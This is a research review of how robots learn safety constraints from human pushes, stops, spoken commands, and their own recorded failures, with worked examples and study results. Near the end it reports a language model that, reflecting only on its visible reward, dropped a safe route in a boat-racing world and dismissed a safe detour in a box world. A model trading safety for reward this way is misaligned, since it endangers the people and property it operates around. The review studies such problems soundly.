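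Now someone pushes the cup further out. Xie and colleagues make two assumptions about this push:

- The push would, on average, lower B if the robot used the person's own limit. At x = 25, the slope of B is 100 − 500/(25 − θ). Moving outwards lowers B only if this slope is negative, so θ must be at least 20 (a slope of exactly zero also counts).
- The person acts before the robot crosses their limit, so θ must be below 25.

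One push has narrowed the range from 0–40 to 20–25. A push in the other direction would have left 0–20. With several weights, each condition is still linear in θ, so it rules out a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. How hard the person pushes has no effect, because multiplying the push by a positive number doesn't change which half-space the condition rules out.

The cut at 20 passes through the robot's guess. This always happens because the robot's plan is the best one for its current guess, so B has zero slope there in every direction. If the guess lay near the edge of the remaining region, a push might remove only a sliver, so the robot should guess near the centre. Finding the centre of mass can take too much computation, so Xie and colleagues use the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region. With only one weight, this is the midpoint, and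 the next guess is 22.5.

### How many corrections the robot needs

Xie and colleagues state that each correction leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/r of the region's volume. If any weights within a distance ρ of some point would satisfy the person, the robot needs at most

K = ln( vᵣ ρʳ / V₀ ) / ln(1 − 1/r), rounded up

corrections, where V₀ is the starting volume and vᵣ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in r dimensions.

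If the starting box has sides of length 10 and the target has a radius of 0.5, the formula gives 7 corrections for two weights, where the target covers 0.785 of the box's 100 units of area. With four weights, it gives 37, because the target fills only 0.308 of the box's 10,000 units of volume and each correction is guaranteed to remove only a quarter of what is left. With 20 weights, it gives 1,240.

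With two weights, the factor slightly overstates how much each correction shrinks the remaining region. If that region is a triangle, a cut through the centre of the largest ellipse inside it can leave 5/9 of the area instead of half. If every cut left that much, the robot would need 9 corrections instead of 7.

In a simulated pendulum task with two weights, the method needed 11.8 corrections on average. The formula gives 16 (the paper's figure of 17.28 leaves out π). A method that also used the size of each correction needed 240. Choosing each guess at random instead of at the centre took 11.9 corrections, with more variation between runs.

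Xie and colleagues prove that if the starting box contains no suitable weights, the remaining region shrinks to zero volume on the edge of the box. Their program therefore checks the last guess before the limit of K corrections and reports a probable misfit if that guess is very close to an edge. When they tested the pendulum with a box that excluded the true weights, the guesses moved to the edge and the program stopped after seven corrections.

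The proof assumes that suitable weights exist outside the box. If the features don't include whether the cup is full, no weights can express the tea limit, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the robot will detect the problem.

### Two games and a pouring robot

Fifteen students tested the method in two simulated games and on a physical robot arm. In the games, they used a keyboard to correct a drone flying through a gate and an arm reaching through a narrow slot. A trial failed if it took more than 25 corrections or the participant gave up. They pushed the physical arm by hand to teach it to pour water into a sink as it moved past, with at most 15 corrections.

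| Task | Trials per person | Successful trials | Corrections per successful trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone and gate | 10 | 89.3% | 15.7 |
| Arm and slot | 10 | 89.3% | 16.5 |
| Pouring water | 5 | 84.0% | 6.9 |

Both games had 20 unknown weights, too many for about 16 corrections to determine, but the participants needed only a constraint that was good enough for the task. All the drone's targets were higher than the gate, so most corrections came near the gate's top edge, and the learned limit matched only that edge. Xie and colleagues expect the drone to fail if a target is below the gate. Corrections provide evidence near the boundary, but only in the places the robot goes during its current task.

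A pouring trial counted as successful if more than 50 grams of water reached the sink. Success therefore shows that the arm learned to pour in roughly the right place, but not how much it spilled. The constraint also covered only the arm's position and tilt, not the movement of the water.

Wrong corrections were the main cause of failure. Each cut is permanent, so one mistaken push can remove the true limit. In the tea example, suppose the person's limit is 28 centimetres and they react only when the cup is at 25. The robot concludes that θ is below 25 and can never learn the right value. Xie and colleagues suggest loosening each cut slightly or filtering out suspicious corrections, but have not tested either. They also give people an emergency stop for when the robot has already gone too far, but the robot learns nothing from it.

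### Takeovers and stops

*Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) also learns from the periods when a person does not intervene. The method labels a car's states and actions "good enough" while a supervisor lets it drive itself, except for the last part of the run before a takeover, which it labels "bad". It can also label the first moments after the takeover "bad", when the car is still in trouble. A learned score must stay below a threshold for the good examples and above it for the bad ones. The car also learns to copy how the supervisor recovered. It learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of human driving. The labels are wrong if the supervisor was looking away when the car did something dangerous.

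A stop gives no direction, so the robot has to work out which upcoming event the person feared. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, model the probability of a stop in state s as

P(stop | s) = 1 − exp( −α E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] )

Here c measures the danger of each future step, and α and γ describe how cautious the person is. If α = 1 and the robot is certain to reach a single hazard with c = 1, a person with γ = 0.8 has a 28 per cent chance of stopping the robot five steps before the hazard, while a person with γ = 0.98 has the same chance 55 steps before it. A robot that misjudges the person's caution will therefore infer the wrong location for the hazard.

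Poletti and colleagues asked 100 volunteers when they would stop a simulated robot in recorded runs. In three of the four runs they plotted, the model came close to the median human answer for at least one value of γ. In a separate test with simulated stops, a robot learned to avoid five hazards, but it subtracted the estimated danger from its reward instead of treating it as a limit.

### Spoken limits

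A person can also name the hazard. In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2025), someone tells a wheeled robot to avoid something, such as a rug. A vision-language model finds the rug in the camera image, and a depth sensor places it on the floor plan. The robot adds this area to its failure set and recomputes the unsafe set based on its speed and turning ability, starting from the previous solution to save time. A safety filter then keeps the robot out of the unsafe set.

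In two simulated homes, only the robot with this filter avoided both the furniture and the areas people had named. A robot whose planner received the same spoken limits, but which had no filter, drove over the rug in one home and collided in the other. The filter also kept a physical robot out of an area marked with caution tape, but increased its trip time from 18 seconds to 26.

The command's wording greatly affected how much area the robot marked off. It marked 0.83 times the true area when the command mentioned the "floormat and weights", but four times the true area when the command said "exercise station". Timing also mattered, because the update took about three seconds. The robot avoided the mat when the command came 6 or 9 seconds into the trip, but at 12 seconds it was too late to avoid the mat completely, and the filter could only steer the robot out as quickly as possible. The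 method only adds areas to the failure set, so a person can't use it to tell the robot that the rug is now allowed.

### Moving the laptop instead of the robot

When a person pushes a robot arm away from a laptop, the push also changes the arm's posture, the length of its path and its distance from everything else on the table, so it is unclear which change the person wanted. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) have the person rearrange the scene instead, while the robot replays the same motion, until that motion is acceptable. If the person moves the laptop but leaves a nearby vase where it is, the laptop must be what matters, because the robot's motion hasn't changed.

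They tested this in a simulated scene with a cup beside the laptop, where the robot had to avoid only the laptop. None of their models could identify which object mattered from corrections to the robot's motion. When they moved the laptop instead, a model that received each object's position relative to the gripper learned nearly the right area to avoid. Two models that had to infer these relations marked too wide an area.

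The same two models did better when the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. After the researchers supplied examples labelled as showing no preference, the models learned almost perfectly that the robot didn't have to avoid the laptop with a closed cup.

Ngui and colleagues made all the corrections themselves and have not tested whether other people would find it natural to edit a scene. They suggest working in extended reality, where a person can move a virtual laptop or fill a virtual cup without risking a spill. But their method learns a feature for the reward, so the robot would still need to turn that feature into a constraint.

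## Telling a safety correction from a preference

A person may push a robot's arm to prevent an injury or to express a preference, and the push can be the same in both cases. Suppose the robot is about to put a mug of hot tea to the right of a plate, and a person pushes the arm so that the mug lands on the left. The person may have done this because there is a toddler on the right, or because they are left-handed.

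The methods in the previous section don't distinguish safety corrections from preferences. Losey and colleagues store every push as a reward weight, while Xie and colleagues store every push as part of a limit. In both cases, the designer decides how to interpret a push before anyone touches the robot.

### What each mistake costs

If the robot stores the left-handed person's wish to have the mug on the left as a constraint, it won't put the mug down when the left side is full. One such refusal is a nuisance, but false constraints add up. If each one independently rules out a tenth of the robot's workable plans, 20 of them leave only 12 per cent.

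If a robot learns to keep hot tea away from a toddler only as a preference, it will do this until the table is crowded or somebody is in a hurry. It may then put the tea within the child's reach because the benefit of saving space or time outweighs the penalty.

Let p be the probability that a push was about safety, H the expected harm from storing a real limit as a preference, and F the expected inconvenience from the opposite mistake. Storing the push as a constraint has the lower expected cost when

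p × H > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + H)

If H is 1,000 times F, the robot should store a constraint whenever p exceeds about 0.1 per cent. Almost every push near hot tea would become a constraint, and the robot would soon be too rigid to be useful. Better evidence about what a person meant by a push is therefore valuable even when storing a constraint is obviously the safe guess.

Treating preferences as rigid constraints can also have advantages. In *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*, Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022) had a program learn what people want from a simulated car, such as comfortable driving. The learned preferences carried over to changed driving scenarios more reliably as constraints than as part of the reward.

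### Raising the price of compliance

A preference and a constraint predict the same behaviour as long as obeying is cheap. To separate them, someone has to make obeying more expensive. In the earlier tea example, the short route over the laptop takes S = 4 steps and the safe route takes D = 6. If people treat crossing the laptop as a penalty worth w steps, the probability that they take the safe route is

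P(safe route) = 1 / (1 + exp(D − S − w))

Now suppose chairs block the usual way round, and the safe route grows to 12 steps.

| Length of safe route | Penalty worth 6 steps | Penalty worth 20 steps | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 12 steps | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 30 steps | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1 |

At 12 steps, one trip by the safe route favours a constraint over the six-step penalty by a factor of 8.4, and two trips favour it by a factor of 70. At the original length, it took 127 trips to reach a factor of 10.

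The test doesn't rule out larger penalties. People switch routes at about D = S + w, so someone who accepts a 12-step detour has shown only that the penalty is worth roughly eight steps or more. However, the robot can test up to the largest number of extra steps it expects a detour to add in that home.

*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) infers a penalty from demonstrations without varying how much must be given up to avoid it. It compares the penalty with the spread of the learned rewards and treats a larger penalty as more likely to be a constraint. But the size of a learned penalty partly reflects how much had to be given up at the time. In the earlier example of learning from pushes, the penalty stopped growing once the robot took the detour, and it would have stopped there whether the person feared for the laptop or just disliked the route.

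Testing a correction this way on a real robot is risky, because the robot has to start carrying a full cup over the laptop, when the safe route is long, to test whether anybody stops it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people supervise an arm placing blocks. The supervisors failed to correct between 2.8 and 11.3 per cent of the arm's planned mistakes, depending on how good the robot was.

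Suppose people miss 11.3 per cent of the corrections they would want to make near the laptop. The chance that nobody pushes is then 0.113 if there is a constraint and about 0.89 if there is only a six-step penalty. So when a person looks away at the wrong moment, the tea passes over the keyboard, and the robot also gets evidence that this is acceptable, because the missing push raises the odds of a penalty over a constraint by a factor of about 8.

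### Safer ways to find out

The simplest substitute is to have the person carry the cup of tea while chairs block the usual route around the laptop. This makes avoiding the laptop take more effort, without relying on anyone to stop the robot. The result may still mislead, because a person with steady hands might carry tea over a laptop but not want a robot to do so.

The robot could also change the hazard by repeating the motion with an empty cup. If the person still pushes the robot away from the laptop, the liquid was not the only reason for the correction. If they let the robot continue, the liquid probably mattered, but the test doesn't show whether they would accept the risk of a spill for a large enough gain.

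Asking users to choose between simulated runs avoids the physical risk. In *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints*, Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues (2024) show users pairs of runs and ask which one they prefer. A neural network uses the answers to infer preferences, such as whether kitchen cupboards should end up closed and which job the robot should do first. They argue that a single reward function fails to distinguish such preferences from requirements.

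Narcomey and colleagues' robot learns only preferences, because they assume that it already knows the hard constraints. This is reasonable for their examples, where the hard constraints are part of the task, such as picking up every small object from the floor, but it doesn't help with a household limit that nobody has written down. Their form of question would still suit the changed-stakes test. The robot could ask the person to choose between a quick route over the laptop and slower and slower routes around it, and note whether they ever switch to the quick one. However, the study used simulated answers, and a real person who isn't waiting for tea may overstate how long a delay they would accept.

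The robot can also ask for the reason. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, which uses a language model to interpret remarks such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" FLEX adds the laptop to the features the robot considers, broadens that feature to cover all electronics, and removes a bowl that no longer matters. By design, it uses the remark only to decide which features matter. It learns from demonstrations how much weight each feature gets in the reward, so it would treat "not over the laptop, please" and "never over the laptop, even if we're late" the same way.

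Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, do use words to estimate how much a feature matters. They point out that a driver who slows the car near roadworks may be thinking of general safety, the workers or a speed limit. Their system combines the push with what the person says. Under its assumptions, the most likely change in a feature's weight is

(v × s × ΔΦ + v × μ) / (v + s)

Here ΔΦ is the change in the feature caused by the push, and μ is the change in weight that a language model infers from the words. The variance v is large for features the person mentioned, and s is small when the words are specific.

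For the laptop, suppose the push removes two steps above the keyboard, so ΔΦ = −2, and the words suggest μ = −10. With v = 1 and s = 0.25, the weight changes by −8.4, compared with −2 for the push alone. The short route now has a total penalty of 4 + 2 × 8.4 = 20.8 points, so the robot will take a 12-step detour to avoid the keyboard, but it will still pass over the keyboard if the detour is 25 steps. In simulated driving and manipulation, adding language cut the error in the learned reward by more than 70 per cent compared with using pushes alone.

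A stated reason may also be wrong. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026), a paper on agents in text-based environments, treats a user's correction as a hypothesis until observations support or contradict it, or the agent checks it. A robot with a temperature sensor could check the claim that a mug is hot, but it can't sense whether the person would ever accept the risk.

### When people step in

Many corrections just help a robot that is stuck, and express neither a safety limit nor a preference. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) studied people supervising software that operates websites. They stepped in to fix errors, impose preferences, help with complicated pages, and sometimes prevent irreversible mistakes. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), some Tesla users switched off the automation because they enjoyed driving.

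Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks. The quality of the robot's latest action said little about when they would take over. Takeovers tended to follow a period in which the robot had stopped making progress, which the team expresses as

V(now) − V(k steps ago) < δ

where V is the estimated value of the robot's situation for completing the task. On new data, a model based on this rule caught 61 per cent of the moments when people were in control, compared with 45 per cent for a model based on bad single actions. Only 17.5 per cent of its alarms were correct, however.

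The person's action was better for the task than the robot's in 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections. The remaining corrections were not necessarily mistakes about safety or taste. The study's instructions and tasks naturally led participants to correct the robot in order to help it. They stepped in when they judged it unsuccessful or too slow, and nothing in the simulation could burn or break. The score also measured only task success, so pushing a cup round a laptop would score worse than letting it take the shortcut.

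A household robot could use a push's effect on its progress as a cue. If it was making good progress and the push slowed it down, the person was probably not trying to help it finish. They may have been correcting a safety problem or expressing a preference, and the robot can't tell which from progress alone.

The reason for a correction also affects how long it should influence the robot. *Q-OIL* adds a reward bonus for steps under human control, and the bonus fades as people intervene less. This suits clumsy help with grasping, where the robot may later find a better way. But if a person pushed the robot to protect a laptop, the robot could return to the shortcut that endangered the laptop once people stopped pushing.

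In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) studied 3,585 corrections from 120 people who watched a robot arm drop blocks into matching holes. Adding the timing of a correction to where the person gripped the arm and which way they first moved it improved early estimates of the intended hole. The benefit disappeared when the team included corrections from the last tenth of the movement. These results concern the person's goal and don't show whether timing reveals alarm.

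Timing also added nothing once the person had let go of the arm, because people usually released it very close to the goal. The constraints in this part of the study were the positions from which a block would fall into its hole, so the result gives little evidence about whether timing could help locate a safety limit.

Wang's November 2026 follow-up, on the same task, separated the behaviour before and after each intervention. One model assumed that the robot's behaviour became steadily less acceptable until the person stepped in. In the team's tests, this model predicted the time left before a correction with an average error of about one second. Shuffling its estimates made the predictions worse, so the gradual decline carried information. People's actions after stepping in were especially useful for identifying the goal. But a person who dislikes a slow approach could produce the same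 gradual decline as one who fears a spill.

Timing also depends on who is supervising the robot. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) found that novices waited for obvious signs, such as the robot stopping, while one participant with intermediate experience gave a stuck robot 10 to 20 seconds to recover. A late push may therefore reflect inexperience or patience rather than a mild preference.

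How people correct a robot also depends on how often it succeeds. In the 2025 block-placing study, Wang and colleagues compared a weak robot, with a planned success rate of 25 per cent, with a strong one, with a planned rate of 75 per cent. They report that people missed 11.3 per cent of necessary corrections with the weak robot and 2.8 per cent with the strong one. The rate of unnecessary corrections was 2.0 per cent with the weak robot and 9.8 per cent with the strong one. The team had expected the opposite and suggests that people hold a capable robot to a higher standard.

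These figures don't fit the rest of the paper's results. The weak robot planned to fail in 48 of 64 trials. If people missed 11.3 per cent of those failures, about a quarter of the trials they left uncorrected would have been failures, but the paper reports 4 per cent. For the strong robot, the same calculation gives 1 per cent, and the paper reports 7. If the two robots' labels were swapped, the calculation would give about 4 and 9 per cent, much closer to the reported 4 and 7. People would then have missed more mistakes by the robot they had reason to trust, as the team originally predicted. The study is good evidence that a robot's competence affects when people intervene, but the direction of the effect is uncertain.

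### Corrections the robot cannot explain

A robot may also lack the feature that a person cares about. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot estimate how well its features explain a push, which they call situational confidence. The estimate compares the actual push, u, with the gentlest push, u*, that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount:

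β = k / ( 2λ (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) )

Here k is the number of dimensions in a push and λ describes how much people dislike effort. Suppose the robot tracks only the cup's height, and a downward push of strength 3 would have lowered the cup as much as the person did. If the person used a strength of 3.2, the bracket is 10.24 − 9 = 1.24, and the robot is fairly confident that they meant to lower the cup. If they used a strength of 5, mostly sideways, the bracket is 25 − 9 = 16 and β is about 13 times smaller, so they were probably trying to change something else.

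The robot converts β into a probability, q, that its features explain the push, and scales its update to the cost weights:

new weights = old weights − α × q × (change in features)

When q is close to 1, the robot learns from the push as usual, and when q is close to 0, it hardly updates what it has learned. In one example, a person pushed the arm to keep a coffee mug upright, but the robot's model included only its distance from the table. Without situational confidence, the robot learned a false rule about the table and began to oscillate, whereas with it the robot mostly ignored the pushes.

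This prevents false learning, but it can also discard a warning. Tilting a full mug is dangerous, and after discounting the push the robot still doesn't know that the angle matters. In another test, 12 people moved a cup of coffee while keeping it away from their bodies. The robot had no feature for distance from the body, and its confidence in every explanation was low. When the people started from a different position, some of their paths also avoided a laptop, and the robot concluded from one of these, with high confidence, that the laptop mattered instead. A household robot that gets a low β should therefore stop and ask what is wrong before it discounts the push.

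Situational confidence (β) doesn't distinguish safety corrections from preferences, even when the robot has the right feature. A straight, efficient push away from a laptop gives a high β whatever the person's reason for it.

### Labels for the reason behind a push

No study appears to have labelled robot corrections as safety or preference and then tested whether a classifier could tell them apart. Bobu and colleagues come closest, because they told participants what to correct and so knew whether the robot's features could explain each push. They used these labels to learn how β relates to q, but the labels don't show whether a person pushed for safety or out of preference.

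In a similar experiment, researchers could tell some participants that a mug is scalding and others that its owner prefers it on the left, then test the classifier on new people and objects. Participants acting on an instruction may not correct the robot with the same timing or force as people who are really alarmed, and researchers could not ethically cause that alarm by putting a child near boiling tea.

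Even if a robot could perfectly identify why a person corrected it, it would not know whether that person would ever allow an exception. A person may push a cup of water away from a keyboard for safety but accept the risk when the keyboard is cheap and they are in a hurry. Someone else may never allow meat on a particular chopping board for religious reasons, although nobody would be hurt. The robot needs to know the reason for a correction to apply it in new situations, and it needs separate evidence about whether any gain could justify an exception.

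## Turning a robot's own failures into rules

Suppose a household robot is putting a plate in a drying rack when its elbow swings out and knocks a glass off the worktop. Nobody was there to push the arm away, so the robot has no correction to learn from, only a recording of what happened.

To turn the recording into a rule, the robot has to detect the failure, find its cause, determine which other situations the rule should cover, and write a limit that a program can check. It can then test the rule on earlier runs, and later revise or drop it.

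### Noticing the accident

Most failure detectors check only whether the robot completed its task. They would miss this accident because the plate is in the rack. These detectors are usually vision-language models that compare images or video of the attempt with the instruction.

REFLECT, a 2023 system by Liu, Bahety and Song, summarised a robot's recorded experience to explain failures and suggest corrections. *FAER* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that REFLECT's test set has 100 simulated and 30 real examples, which include sound. Sound would help a robot detect a glass breaking out of view. AHA (2024) altered simulated demonstrations to produce a larger set of about 49,000 questions about failures. *I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) lists seven types of failure in AHA: six control errors, such as an incomplete grasp, and one in which the robot handles the wrong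 object. None of the seven covers a robot's elbow hitting an object that isn't part of the task.

*RoboFAC* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2025) records 9,440 failed runs of 14 simulated and 6 real tasks, with questions about what went wrong, at which step, and how to recover. Its model averaged 79.1 out of 100 on questions held back from training, compared with 57.4 for GPT-4o. With the model's advice between attempts, a real robot arm completed 61 per cent of its trials within five attempts, compared with 47.5 per cent without advice.

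I-FailSense was trained on recordings of successful runs paired with the wrong instruction, such as a robot turning a block right paired with the instruction to turn it left. It classified 90 per cent of simulated runs correctly, and 74 per cent of real ones after further training on real recordings. Grislain and colleagues also report that it detected 89 per cent of 400 failures generated using AHA's method. That set contained no successes, so a detector that labelled every run a failure would have scored 100 per cent.

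The task in the FAER benchmark is to detect whether anything unexpected happened, which fits the case of the broken glass better. The benchmark has 3,323 episodes of 65 tasks in simulated homes, where a program made the robot drop an object, fail to grasp it or fail to find it. The rates below are calculated from the precision and recall that the two papers report.

| Detector | Test | Failures missed | Normal runs wrongly flagged |
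|---|---|---|---|
| I-FailSense | Its own, simulated | 13% | 6% |
| I-FailSense | Its own, real | 21% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | FAER | 28% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | FAER | 33% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | FAER | 61% | 15% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | FAER | 7% | 91% |

Detectors do worse on recordings from other laboratories. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) tested 13 detectors on 2,197 attempts from 14 public collections. They scored each detector by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successes it recognised, so guessing scores 0.5. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 0.77. Guardian, the detector that Pacaud and colleagues trained on generated failures, scored 0.85 on one of its own collections but 0.63 on average. RoboFAC's model scored 0.51 and a version of I-FailSense 0.50. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026,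 which may do better.

Navasardyan and colleagues found that the detectors were most reliable when an object's motion revealed the failure. When success depended on whether two parts touched, as in assembly tasks, no detector scored above 0.60. When the evidence was ambiguous, the model whose reasoning they examined tended to assume success. Cropping the video to the region needed to judge the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's score by 2.3 points. For the plate, however, a crop chosen from the instruction would show the rack and might cut out the glass.

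A household robot therefore needs a second check that doesn't depend on the task. The robot could compare the objects in the room before and after each job, and look for any that weren't part of the job but have moved, fallen or disappeared.

### Finding the cause

The glass may have broken because the robot planned a path for its gripper without checking its elbow, because someone moved the glass after the robot last looked, or for both reasons. Checking the whole arm would address the first cause, and looking again before moving would address the second.

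Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *Which Hand Was Late?*, measured how a wrong diagnosis affects repairs. In their simulation, one robot arm turns a key while another pushes a door. In 386 attempts, the door stayed shut because the arms acted at different times, the push was too weak, or both. Repairs based on a single named cause fixed 211 of these attempts within two tries. A policy that first tried the correction for the named cause, then both corrections together, fixed 297, as many as a policy given the true cause.

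Misidentifying the cause of a failure can also make the next attempt more dangerous. When the key hand was late, the pushing hand's sensors recorded the usual force against a door that stayed shut. This looks like a push that was too weak, so a repair based on those sensors would make the robot push harder. The robot could also misdiagnose the fallen glass, because a force sensor in the wrist doesn't register a knock at the elbow. Its log might show a smooth movement and a glass that fell with no apparent cause.

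A vision-language model's answer about the cause isn't always reliable. Bonin and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL 8B about the late key hand in three wordings, and its answers scored from 0.47 to 0.98 depending on the wording, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity identified the late hand almost perfectly, so the information was present in the model even when its answer was wrong.

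A more reliable test is to replay the accident and change one thing at a time. In 119 of the door attempts, both the timing and the force were wrong. Correcting only the timing opened the door in 3 of them, correcting only the force opened it in none, and correcting both opened it in all 119. For the glass, the robot could replay its movement in a simulator with the elbow tucked in. If the glass doesn't break, changing the elbow's path is at least sufficient to prevent the accident.

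*BetaMem* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar safeguard for the rules that govern a robot's memory, such as when to trust an old record of where a key is. The system traces a failure to one step in handling the memory, changes the rule for that step, and keeps the change only if it passes a test on separate replayed episodes. These rules are not about physical safety, but a diagnosis of the broken glass also needs testing, because it is only a hypothesis until a test supports it.

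### How far the lesson reaches

Suppose the replay confirms that the elbow's path was the problem. The robot could write any of these rules:

- **Too narrow:** the elbow must not pass through the spot where the glass stood.
- **Too broad:** no part of the arm may come within 50 centimetres of anything made of glass.
- **About right:** every part of the arm must stay at least 5 centimetres from any breakable object that the task doesn't require it to touch.

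The first rule fails as soon as someone puts a glass elsewhere. Under the second, the robot can no longer put glasses away, yet it may still knock over a china cup. The third can be written as a constraint that a planner or safety filter can check:

c = 5 − min dᵢⱼ ≤ 0 at every step

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance in centimetres between part i of the arm and breakable object j, excluding objects the robot is meant to handle. A rule about the order of events would need temporal logic instead.

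The robot can then test each rule on its old recordings. Suppose it has 200: one of the accident, four of runs in which the arm passed within 3 centimetres of something breakable, and 195 of harmless runs.

| Rule | Accident stopped | Near misses stopped | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | Yes | 0 of 4 | 0 of 195 |
| Too broad | Yes | 4 of 4 | 150 of 195 |
| About right | Yes | 4 of 4 | 6 of 195 |

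All three rules pass a test that contains only the accident. The test also needs near misses to show that the narrow rule allows too much, and harmless runs to show that the broad rule blocks too much. The third rule blocks six harmless runs, which show where it may need revising. For example, a slow arm could safely work with a smaller margin on a crowded shelf.

Old recordings contain few accidents, so a weak rule can pass the test by chance. A rule that prevents only half of all elbow accidents has a 50 per cent chance of passing a test with one accident, and a 3 per cent chance of passing one with five. The recordings also don't show what the robot would do under the new rule. An elbow that rises to avoid a glass may hit the cupboard above it, so the robot should first try the new movement in simulation or very slowly.

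### Rules from robots that explore

*Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes real robots that store rules of this kind. In the paper's system, RAX, a language model writes and runs the robot's control programs, observes what happens and revises them. The model itself doesn't change. RAX keeps what it learns in a store of programs, notes and tested skills.

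One mobile robot turned on the spot and swung the rear of its base into a cabinet. From then on, before every base movement, the program checked for obstacles in the whole area the base would sweep through. This rule is about as general as it should be. A rule about that cabinet would have been too narrow and a ban on turning too broad, but this one applies to any obstacle and covers the part of the robot that caused the collision.

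The same robot overloaded its wrist when it lifted a bucket while squatting. An operator told it to stand up first, and the robot saved this as a rule in its bucket-lifting skill. Because the operator supplied the remedy, the case doesn't show that the robot could have found it alone.

In a third case, similar to the broken glass, a robot arm in an unusual posture drove its elbow into a camera. Afterwards the program allowed only more natural postures and kept the arm away from the cameras. It later refused to pick up a banana because the forearm would have passed within about a centimetre of the same camera, and prompted the operator to move it. The rule worked on a new task, but it names cameras, so it wouldn't necessarily protect a glass in the same place.

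When Huang and colleagues changed a task in which the robot had to find a hidden cube, the language model checked its new code against old and current sensor recordings before continuing. This is the same kind of test as the one on the 200 runs. But the collisions are individual cases, so they don't measure how many accidents the rules prevent.

### A memory of unsafe episodes

Zhao, Du and An (2026), in *Learning Safe Robot Planning from Unsafe Experiences*, compared a memory of unsafe episodes with fixed rules. Their system records the command, scene, resulting harm and time of each episode. Before the robot carries out a new command, the system looks for similar episodes and blocks the command if it finds a close match. It also condenses repeated episodes into general rules, such as blocking any push on a fragile object, and gives each rule a confidence score. Over 200 interactions, it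 turned 78 episodes into 12 rules.

They tested the system on 50 scenarios with a wheeled robot, starting from 10 stored violations.

| Method | Safe | Task completed | Safe commands blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 52% | 98% | 0% |
| Fixed rules | 78% | 89% | 11% |
| Episodic memory | 94% | 97% | 3% |

The memory did better than the fixed rules in every comparison, although the result depends on how good those rules were. Zhao and colleagues call the experiments preliminary, and a 6 per cent rate of unsafe outcomes is high for a hard limit.

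In their example, the system matched a command to push a glass vase with an earlier breakage, blocked it, and had the planner drive round the vase. That command mentioned the fragile object, whereas "Put the plate in the rack" sounds harmless and the glass appears only in the scene. If the system gives the scene little weight, it will let the elbow accident happen again, but if it gives the scene a lot of weight, it may block every job near a glass. To prevent the accident, the memory would have to record the arm's path as well.

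### Rules from a one-bit warning

Sometimes a robot learns only that something it did was dangerous. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, tested whether a language model can work out a rule from that. The method, EPO-Safe, repeats three steps:

1. The model plans several runs of a task under its current written rules.
2. A program marks each dangerous step with a warning that gives no reason.
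3. The model reads the runs, the rewards and the warnings, and rewrites its rules.

The tests used five small grid worlds, each with a visible reward and a hidden score that also counts safety. In one, the shortest route pushes a box into a corner, where it gets permanently stuck. The model learned that entering the box's square is dangerous from the north but safe from the west. A similar rule for a household robot might be that it can nudge a glass near the edge towards the wall but not away from it.

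After three rounds of three runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a median of zero warnings in all five worlds. It didn't always find the best safe route. In a world that penalises a forbidden square even when no supervisor is present, its median hidden score was 25 when 41 was possible.

Gallego also had the model reflect on its reward without the warnings. In a boat-racing world, Claude began with a safe route and a hidden score of 20, but two rounds of reflection lowered that score to −10. The reward the model could see also fell, from 10 to −5. In the box world, the model dismissed the safe detour as inefficient.

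This decline did not occur in every world. In one, an item on the direct route made the robot's later actions mostly random, which also lowered its reward, so reflecting on reward alone was enough to learn to avoid the item. The comparison is also flawed because the model received the message "No safety warnings" after every run, even the dangerous ones. That message was falsely reassuring, and a model that received no message might have been more careful. Still, a robot rewarded only for shelving plates has no reason to change how it moves its elbow near the glass.

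When half of all harmless steps triggered a false warning, the average hidden score fell by only 15 per cent. The loss ranged from zero in some worlds to 59 per cent in the one with the absent supervisor. In the boat race, a false-warning rate of 5 per cent did more harm than higher rates. Gallego suggests that a few false warnings misled the model, while many made it look for patterns.

One rule the model wrote for itself was to treat an action as dangerous only after warnings in at least two runs. In a home, a robot following this rule might break two glasses before it treated the action as dangerous. The rule also works poorly when warnings are very unreliable. If half of all harmless steps trigger a warning, a harmless step has a 50% chance of being flagged in at least two of three runs.

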